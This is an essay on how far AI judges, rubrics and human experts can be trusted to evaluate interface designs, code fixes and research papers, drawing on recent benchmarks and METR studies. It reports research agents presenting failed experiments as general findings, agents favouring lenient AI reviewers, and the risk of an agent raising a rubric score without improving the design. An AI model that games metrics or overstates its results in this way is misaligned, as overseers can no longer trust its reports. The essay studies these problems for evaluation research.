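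But much of the disagreement was a real difference in taste. Thirteen of the designers explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. GPT-5 helped sort the explanations, and the same few trade-offs recurred. Some designers wanted a calm screen with few options, and others wanted more information in one view. Some found light colours trustworthy, while others thought dark ones looked more expensive. They also disagreed about decorative pictures, and about whether to show one prominent button or several functions.

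These designers were answering questions that the description had left open, not overlooking mistakes that their colleagues had spotted. A company could answer many of those questions before anyone starts designing. If a shop has decided it wants a light, sparse look, a dark and crowded page is wrong for that shop, even if half of all designers would like it.

### Whose answer counts as correct

Researchers who train an automated judge on designers' votes usually treat the majority's choice in each pair of designs as the correct answer. With a typical split of 15 to 5, a judge that always matched the majority would still disagree with an individual designer about a quarter of the time, and no judge that gives everyone the same answer can do much better.

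The automated judges fell well short of that limit. Peng and colleagues tested several on pairs they had kept out of the training data. One was a small model built to assess screens. They trained one version of it on all 20 designers' choices and a separate version for each designer on that designer's choices alone.

| Judge | How often it chose the same screen as an individual designer |
|---|---|
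| Small model, no training on these designers | 55.1% |
| Small model, trained on 7,200 choices by all 20 designers | 57.5% |
| Small model, trained on 360 choices by that designer | 60.2% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 57.7% |
| GPT-5, shown eight of that designer's choices | 58.9% |
| Another designer | 62.4% |

The best automated judge predicted a designer's choice almost as well as another designer would, but both accuracy rates are closer to 50%, which is chance, than to 100%. A designer's own 360 choices were more useful for predicting that designer's choices than 7,200 from the whole group, although the advantage was under three points and all the designers were tested on the same 120 pairs.

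A company could therefore train a judge on the taste of its own head of design, who would need about 90 minutes to compare 600 pairs. But a judge that is right 60% of the time would still disagree with this person on two pairs out of five. The company would also have to decide whose taste to copy, a choice it can't make from the training data.

### A detailed rubric brings judges closer to designers

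The designers in that experiment had no shared criteria, whereas Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FigmaEval*, gave their judges a detailed rubric. The researchers turned 84 public projects from Figma, a popular design program, into briefs that required 783 screens in total. Each brief fixed the content, the brand's colours and typefaces, and the available pictures, but left the layout open. Eleven AI models produced the designs, working as agents inside Figma. Professional designers then compared pairs of designs for the same brief without knowing which models had made them.

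Separately, three model judges scored every design using a rubric of 22 items worth 53 points in total. The rubric draws on established usability principles and on faults that designers had found in agents' work. Each item describes what earns each score. For example, a design gets 0 points for button emphasis if a destructive action looks like the default, and 3 if the layout clearly leads users to the intended action.

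With all the criteria written out, the automated judges favoured the same design as the designers in 76.58% of comparisons. The figure was 65.6% when the judges gave an overall score with no written criteria, and 71.2% when they used six broad headings. Writing out all the criteria thus reduced disagreements by almost a third, which is good evidence that a rubric can transfer some of a designer's expertise to a machine.

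A rubric can also help train a model. Huang and colleagues damaged finished screens in 20 ways based on the rubric and recorded Claude Opus 5 repairing them. They then trained a small model on 1,485 of these recordings. In 100 comparisons, designers preferred the trained model's work 90 times and the untrained version's twice. Because people made these comparisons, the gain can't come only from exploiting flaws in the model judges.

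It is harder to say whether 76.58% is close to the best possible result, because Huang and colleagues do not report how often two designers agreed. The 62.4% from the phone screens is a poor substitute, because these designs differed far more in quality. Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons and Gemini 3.5 Flash won 14%. The designers were also told to consider how complete, well organised, attractive and usable each design was, and the rubric uses much the same criteria. They might have agreed with the rubric less if they had been asked which design was more original.

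Many of the designs also had obvious faults. The judges' comments mentioned too much empty space in 70% of the designs and overlapping elements in 55%. Something on the screen was illogical or contradicted the data in 68%, such as a progress bar that didn't match its number. Few designers would defend such faults. As agents stop making them, the remaining differences between designs will be more like those the designers disagreed about in the phone-screen experiment, and a rubric may agree with designers less.

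### Why ranking models is easier than judging one design

The same rubric did better at ranking the models than at comparing individual designs. It put 48 of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven models in the same order as the designers did. The other seven pairs, six reversals and a tie, were all among five models that the designers had barely separated, with win rates between 46.8% and 49.5%.

Averaging explains the difference. Suppose designers prefer one model's work to another's on 80% of the 84 tasks, and the judge agrees with them on any given task 76.58% of the time. The judge will then favour the better model on

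0.80 × 0.766 + 0.20 × 0.234 ≈ 66% of tasks.

That is about 55 tasks out of 84. The judge will favour the better model on more than half the tasks about 999 times in 1,000, even though it is wrong on nearly a quarter of tasks. This assumes its mistakes don't depend on which model it is judging. If a judge always prefers crowded screens, adding more tasks will not cancel the bias.

A shop choosing between two versions of its checkout page has only one comparison, so it cannot average out errors. An agent that changes one detail at a time will also produce versions that are much closer in quality than the best and worst models are. Among the five closely matched models, the rubric agreed with the designers on only three of the ten pairs. With win rates that close, even the designers' ranking may have been partly due to chance.

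### Scoring a page without finding its flaws

A useful reviewer also has to say what is wrong with a design. *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models score web pages, find their flaws and fix them. For the scoring test, three professional designers rated each of 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, such as colour and layout. The researchers discarded the ratings of seven designers who had given every page the same extreme score. Agreement among the remaining 44, measured by alpha, averaged 0.37.

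The scores from seven leading models had correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' average ratings. The published reliability figures imply that a single designer's ratings should have a correlation of only about 0.49 with the average of three others, so on this test a leading model is about as useful as one more designer. One more designer would add little, though. Reaching a reliability of 0.9, where a second panel of the same size would give nearly the same ratings, would take the average of about 16 designers.

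Deliberate damage to the pages barely changed the scores. Deng and colleagues altered details such as the size of one label in a group, then had two of the models score the pages again. The overall score stayed the same for 83.5% of the pages with Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8-Max. Some of the damage was mild, but an agent that used these scores as a guardrail metric could make many such changes without lowering the score.

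Models did much better when they could see the original and damaged pages side by side. Claude Opus 5 identified the damaged version 91.1% of the time. The researchers then asked which kinds of flaw the page had and where. A model succeeded only if it picked the right version, named exactly the right categories and marked every affected area and no others.

| Model | Picked the damaged page | Also named and located every flaw | Repaired the page |
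|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% |

The test behind the 24.7% figure was very strict, because missing any flaw on a page counted as failure and nearly half the pages had more than one. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 37.4% of pages with a single flaw and 1.7% of pages with four to six. The results include no score for designers on the same task, so they don't show how many designers would have caught every flaw, including ones as small as a slightly enlarged label.

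Models repaired far more pages than they could diagnose, but for the repair task they also received the page's source code, where a flaw can be easier to find than in a screenshot. If four labels have a size of 14 and the fifth has a size of 16, a model can correct the fifth from the code without detecting the mismatch in the screenshot. When Deng and colleagues removed the screenshots, Kimi-K3's repair rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%. Qwen3.8-Max relied much more on the screenshots, and its rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

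A model could also correctly identify the damaged page and its kinds of flaw but fail to repair it. Still, a correct diagnosis raised the repair rates of the three models tested by between 9 and 24 points, compared with repairs made without a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis lowered Kimi-K3's rate by 17.5 points. A company could therefore let an agent fix inconsistencies in a page's code and check the result, but it shouldn't treat a successful repair as proof that the agent can judge the page.

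The example shop has particular reason for caution, because the leading models' scores correlated with the designers' ratings at only 0.29 on average for online shops, compared with 0.67 for social and entertainment pages. A page can also beat its rivals without being good. When the models designed pages themselves, the strongest won nearly 80% of their comparisons but averaged only about 3.2 out of 5, on a scale the researchers had adjusted to match the designers' ratings. Before that adjustment, the model judge scored pages about 0.8 points higher than the designers did.

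### Experts who find different problems

Usability experts who examine the same interface find different problems, even though a fault such as a broken button is less open to interpretation than a question of taste. Researchers call this disagreement the *evaluator effect* and have documented it since at least 1998.

Competent experts can list different problems because each one misses some. Suppose a checkout page has 20 problems, and each expert has a 40% chance of noticing each one. An expert will find eight on average. Two experts will find about 13 in total, but only about three will be on both lists, even though the experts could agree that all 13 are real. Five experts would find about 18, or somewhat fewer if some problems are hard for everyone to notice. Hiring more reviewers therefore helps with this kind of disagreement, but someone has to make a decision to settle a dispute about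 dark colours.

Experts may also disagree about whether a reported problem is worth fixing. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, had an AI model play customers on the websites of ten British banks and fashion retailers, such as a retiree looking for a credit card or a young professional looking for trousers. Another step turned each visit into recommendations, such as showing numeric clothing sizes next to letters. Three doctoral students with experience in company engineering teams then judged 43 of the recommendations on whether each would make a real difference to the customer in question.

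When the three worked alone, their agreement score was 0.38. They then debated their differences and changed nine verdicts, which raised the score to 0.72. Some of the original disagreement evidently came from unclear standards or missed details, though people in a debate may also give way to whoever argues best.

The model judge, GPT-5.4, was too lenient at first and approved 43% of the recommendations that the people had rejected. An instruction to be "very harsh" raised its agreement with the majority verdict from 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, closer to the 0.72 that the people reached after their debate and higher than the 0.38 they reached alone. The comparison with 0.38 overstates the model's advantage, because a majority verdict reached after a debate is a steadier target than one person's opinion. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also amounts to a change in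 only two or three of the 43 verdicts.

When people disagree about whether a criticism is correct, they can act on it and see whether the page improves. *UXBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 41 working web pages. Eight models explored each page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, so they could find problems that a screenshot wouldn't show, such as a form that rejects an entry without an explanation. Each model wrote a report, and the same coding agent then repaired the page using that report.

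A model judge scored the pages on a five-point scale, and six people with design experience rated them without knowing which model had written each report. Compared with the unrepaired pages, average scores rose by 0.14 to 0.22 points from the judge and by 0.17 to 0.35 points from the people. Both gains are modest, but it is encouraging that the human ratings rose as well. The coding agent might have made some of these improvements without a report.

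The judge and the people agreed that GPT-5.4 wrote the most useful reports, but they disagreed about much of the rest. For example, the judge ranked Kimi-K2.5 second, while the people ranked it sixth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.635, but with only eight models, that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found that people gave higher scores than the judge did to repaired dashboards, charts and mobile screens in particular, and suggest that the judge was less sensitive to polish and visual coherence. They recommend using such judges alongside studies with people.

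### What a rubric hands over and what it leaves out

A rubric works best for a standard that designers can state precisely. The guidelines behind the web-page tests by Deng and colleagues require the contrast between ordinary text and its background to be at least 4.5 to 1, and a short program can check this for every word on a page. They also allow at most five text sizes and recommend spacing in multiples of eight pixels. The contrast rule comes from an accessibility standard that helps people with poor eyesight, but the spacing rule is mainly a convention that keeps a product tidy, and a good designer might break it on purpose.

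Rubrics can also cover things that customers never see. In one task set by Huang and colleagues, designs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had nearly equal scores for appearance. Sonnet scored 2.00 out of 2 for grouping related parts in the design file, which lets a colleague move a whole section at once. DeepSeek left the parts ungrouped and scored 0.11. An A/B test would not reveal this difference, but DeepSeek's file would take more work to edit.

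None of the 22 items gives credit for originality. One item on overall polish, worth 2 of the 53 points, covers visual appeal. A design that looked exactly like a competitor's could get full marks, and an agent that kept the highest-scoring version would have no reason to try anything unusual. Adding an originality item would not be straightforward, because a judge would need to know what competitors' pages look like and how much novelty the company wants.

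Fit with the brand is missing too. The briefs supplied a brand's colours and typefaces, and a program can check whether an agent used them. But a bank and a toy shop could use the same blue and want to make very different impressions. A judge can at least look for the intended impression if the company has written it down. The phone-screen experiment suggests that some of this knowledge is easier to show through examples than to write down, since a designer's past choices improved predictions of the next ones without any stated rule.

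Tastes also change. Designers in that experiment often described the screen they preferred as "modern", a word that will describe different designs in five years. A fixed rubric, or a judge trained on votes from 2025, will keep giving high scores to the styles of its time until somebody updates it. An agent could help by collecting recent designs, but somebody has to decide whether a new fashion suits the company.

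A rubric may even reward manipulative design. A layout gets full marks for emphasis if it clearly leads users to the intended action, which Amazon's Prime sign-up page did very well. The page might still have lost points under another item, which penalises misleading controls, but no item covers whether users understand what they are about to pay. The rubric that Wang and colleagues used does include such an item. The same judge could therefore approve or reject the Prime page depending on which items the rubric includes.

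### Do customers do better with the designs that experts prefer?

None of the five studies observed customers making real purchases or tracked a brand's reputation over time. Designers, researchers and AI models made all the judgements. An automated judge could agree perfectly with designers and still choose pages that customers find harder to use. Chowdhury and colleagues say that future work should measure conversion rates before and after a company follows the recommendations.

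A company could test its designers' judgement by running A/B tests on pairs of pages where they clearly agreed which was better. If their choice really won 60% of the time, the company would need about 200 pairs to distinguish that reliably from a coin toss. At 68,000 visitors per arm, the example shop would need about 27 million visitors, or five years of traffic. A large platform could run the tests in weeks. When the designers' choice lost, the company would also have to compare later orders and complaints, because the other page might have won by hiding a charge.

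The 76.58% agreement also comes from designs that nobody had selected for high rubric scores, so it may not hold once an agent is trying to raise that score. To find out, a company could have designers compare the agent's highest-scoring version with an earlier one every few dozen rounds, without telling them which is which. If the score keeps rising after the designers stop preferring the newer version, the agent has learned to satisfy the rubric without improving the design.

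## Expert review: what it catches and how far it can be trusted

Using designers to check a rubric makes sense only if they notice real faults the rubric leaves out. Software is a good place to test whether experts do this, because researchers can run automated tests on an agent's code and then have an experienced programmer review the code that passed.

### Code that passed the tests but not the maintainers

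In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of this kind. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that users reported in public software projects and an automated grader tests each fix. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models for three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for corrections, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

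To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR's published averages imply that they accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Dividing 40% by 68% gives 59%, so about 41% of the passing changes fell short of the human standard. METR's own summary is "roughly half". With only 47 human changes in the sample, the true acceptance rate for human changes could be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone puts the shortfall anywhere between 27% and 51%.

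Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests could catch many of those. They rejected others for poor quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Quality problems did not become steadily rarer as models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had more changes rejected for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

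The tests erred mostly by passing bad changes, so a pass was a weak reason to release a change. When maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 reported problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix, so a fail was a good reason to discard a change.

The newest agent in the study dates from late 2025, and the human fixes averaged only 17 lines. Each agent also had a single attempt, whereas a programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. There is also no good evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. If only the leading model of each period is counted, the difference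 shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Research that its reviewers rejected

Agents had a much larger task in the experiment behind the claim of a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and that were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on the conference's six-point scale.

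One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing almost everything that broke. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial data, then presented the failures as general findings. One author, Viet Nguyen, called such an inference "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at the conference, though a program could have caught that fault without an expert.

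Other AI systems had already pointed out many of the faults. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers throughout. One reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It objected to hand-picked examples, as the human experts later did. But it listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which a company should expect if it lets an agent choose its own reviewers.

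The human experts helped mainly by recognising which faults were fatal. We don't know whether the AI reviewers could have approved a good paper, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have judged them correctly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

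Blind review would remove some of the bias but add a lot of noise. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so chance alone would produce disagreement on 37.5%. The agreement score is then 1 − 0.25/0.375, or about 0.33, which is much closer to the 0.25 for designers comparing screens than to the 0.87 for researchers confirming security flaws.

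### Progress on tasks that need judgement

Models are also getting better at this kind of work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks with no automatic check. In one, a model designs a new test of AI systems, and METR's staff judge whether they could use it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models' designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". The staff still considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

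The speed of this improvement is hard to estimate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task leading models can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's main set of tasks. METR has no such figure for judgement because it has only a few tasks that test it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

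Models may eventually judge quality as well as a company's staff do, but the company can't predict when it can stop checking from a single year's improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline".

### Can experts pick the winners?

Experts' judgement also needs testing, because A/B tests have often shown it to be wrong. Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates of between 8% and 33% for ideas that product teams had thought worth building. Many of the other ideas did harm. O'Reilly reproduces figures showing that a third of Microsoft's ideas improved the intended metric, a third had no effect and a third made it worse.

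Experts also overlook good ideas. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, describe a 2012 proposal to change how Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority. When someone finally tested it, revenue rose by 12%.

These figures show that teams are overconfident, but not that they lack skill. Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas, of which 30 would raise sales, and it chooses 100 to test. Choosing at random would yield about three winners. If ten of the team's choices succeed, it has done more than three times as well as chance, even though the other 90 failed. The success rate also depends on how much room is left for improvement. Bing's rate was lower than that of Microsoft as a whole, and Bing's managers attributed this to the product already being well optimised.

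To measure skill, a company would have to ask its specialists for forecasts before each test. Suppose they name the 20 most promising of 100 ideas, and ten of the 100 turn out to win. A list picked at random would include two winners on average. It would include five or more only about one time in 40, so a list that good would be fair evidence of skill. Avasare's remark that Claude's ideas win less often than a senior product manager's suggests that experience helps, though it is one executive's impression.

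AI experts had mixed success at predicting the results of the research experiment. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, and their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 30%. But nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

A designer whose page loses an A/B test may still be right about the design, since a page with a hidden charge can win the test. But if specialists often misjudge sales, where they can learn the result in two weeks, there is more reason to doubt their confidence about a brand's reputation in three years.

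### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite attitudes to experts. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who made good decisions under pressure. In 2009 they tried to settle when intuition is reliable, and found in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns. It requires an environment regular enough that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

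Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet the conditions, because the outcomes they try to predict are close to unpredictable. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

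An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. A professional may also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. Auditors, in Kahneman and Klein's example, may judge money owed to a company well but do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Design, brand and security work likewise each include some tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions and others that don't.

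| What the expert says | The feedback experts get on such judgements | Trust without other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "People will get stuck on this form" | Watching users try it shows the answer in minutes | High, after many such sessions |
| "This page will sell more" | An A/B test, if the company tells the designer the result | Low without a record of good forecasts |
| "This will hurt the brand within three years" | Late, and mixed up with prices, rivals and news | Low |
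| "An attacker can get in this way" | The attack works or it doesn't | High, and easy to check |
| "This product is secure" | A year without a breach, which proves little | Low |

A brand manager can still know a lot about which promises the company has made and which offers led to complaints. If the manager has the authority to decide what the brand should be, saying that a joke doesn't suit it may be a decision rather than a forecast.

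Where experts do badly, one remedy is to replace them with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between professionals' judgements and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, the professionals in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. The rules did better mostly because they were consistent. In a separate experiment, a researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. A model judge trained on one designer's past choices might likewise outdo the designer by being more consistent.

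But the researcher could only discover this because the patients had independent diagnoses. Kahneman and Klein list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the conditions for building a useful formula, and a hard-to-test goal usually lacks one. A company that can't measure brand damage can't show that a formula predicts it better than its brand manager does.

### Three claims about why experts remain necessary

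People who say that AI systems still need experts may mean that experts are needed to set the goal, to catch what tests miss, or to take responsibility for the decision. These claims rest on different evidence, and better models are more likely to make some of them false than others.

There is some direct evidence that models are weak at setting goals. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) found that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Models may well get better at this. An agent can also interview managers, draft a goal and point out contradictions in it. But however skilled it is, it can't find out how much risk the example shop is willing to take with customers' data if nobody there has decided. Someone will still have to make that decision, though it often calls for an owner or manager more than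 a specialist. A security engineer can explain what harm a flaw might do without having the right to accept that risk for everyone else.

The claim that experts catch what tests miss has the most evidence behind it, but it is also the most likely to stop being true. METR's maintainers found faults in code that had passed its tests, and ChatGPT's testers sensed that something was off before the April update. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than Claude Opus 4, AI reviewers found many of the research papers' faults, and agents told to look for security flaws found hundreds in live applications. A company can check whether it still needs a particular expert review by planting known faults in some work, leaving other work sound, and having a model and an expert each review all of it. If the model finds as many faults as the expert with no more false alarms, the expert can review less.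 The company has to repeat this check when the agent or the product changes, and it needs someone who knows enough to plant realistic faults.

However well models perform, someone will still have to answer for decisions unless law or custom changes. The FTC brought its complaint about Prime against Amazon, and it would have done so even if an agent had designed the page. But being answerable doesn't make people decide well. Amazon's executives restored the confusing page because they also had to answer for subscriptions. A person who approves fifty of an agent's changes a day may hardly read them, which would leave the company with someone to blame but no additional check. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of "automation bias", the tendency of people to become passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge.

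### Dividing the work

An expert's time goes furthest in writing criteria, because an automated grader can apply them thousands of times. The criteria will favour faults that the expert has seen before and can put into words. Researchers got beyond that with the nurses by asking about specific babies instead of general principles. They drew out a list of warning signs, some of them missing from the medical literature, and then used it to train new nurses. A shop could similarly ask its designer about twenty screens the designer had rejected. The nurses' list supports Avasare's view that a company can write down much of what its experts know, though doing so may take skilled interviewing, and nobody can tell how much is still missing.

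Klein's *premortem* is useful for goals that nobody has fully defined. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, then spend two minutes writing down why. The exercise takes little effort and lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. But they can name only disasters they can imagine, and someone still has to turn the answers into tests.

Reviewing a sample shows how often an agent gets things wrong, but it stops few mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent releases 300 changes a month and 5% of them, or 15, have a serious fault. An expert who reviews 30 at random will see one or two of the faulty ones, and the other 13 or 14 will go out. If the expert finds none, the fault rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The shop should therefore have someone review every change that affects payments or personal data, and a sample of the rest.

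An expert as strict as METR's maintainers would also object to about nine of the sound changes in that sample. Most of the nine would probably need only small corrections, since METR's maintainers judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to acceptance on average. But a company that counted every objection as a fault would think its agent much worse than it is. The company can correct for this as METR did, by mixing in earlier human work without telling the reviewer which changes are human.

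Review also gets more expensive as agents take on longer tasks. Grading the research papers took experts days, and measuring how well people would do the same work costs even more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

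Attacking the product before release makes the best use of expert intuition, because experts quickly learn whether each attack worked. AI agents can do much of the searching, leaving people to confirm the findings and try less familiar routes. The same approach works for manipulative design, where someone outside the team could try to cancel a subscription in a hurry or guess the final price before reaching the last page. But people tend to look for the kinds of flaw they already know, and testers paid per flaw have a reason to report trivial ones.

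A veto gives an expert's warning some force, which the warnings about ChatGPT lacked, but it also delays releases and blocks some good changes. Whether experts veto too much or too little depends on what the company rewards. A security reviewer who takes the blame for breaches but gets no credit for sales will block too much, and by Herley's argument no event will prove the reviewer wrong. A reviewer whose bonus depends on sales will hardly ever use the veto. The company could limit both problems by making a veto expire after a few days unless the expert can name the harm and propose a way to check for it. A manager who wants to release the change anyway would have to explain why in a signed statement. After a year, the company could review which warnings its later checks had confirmed, giving the expert some of the feedback that the job otherwise lacks.
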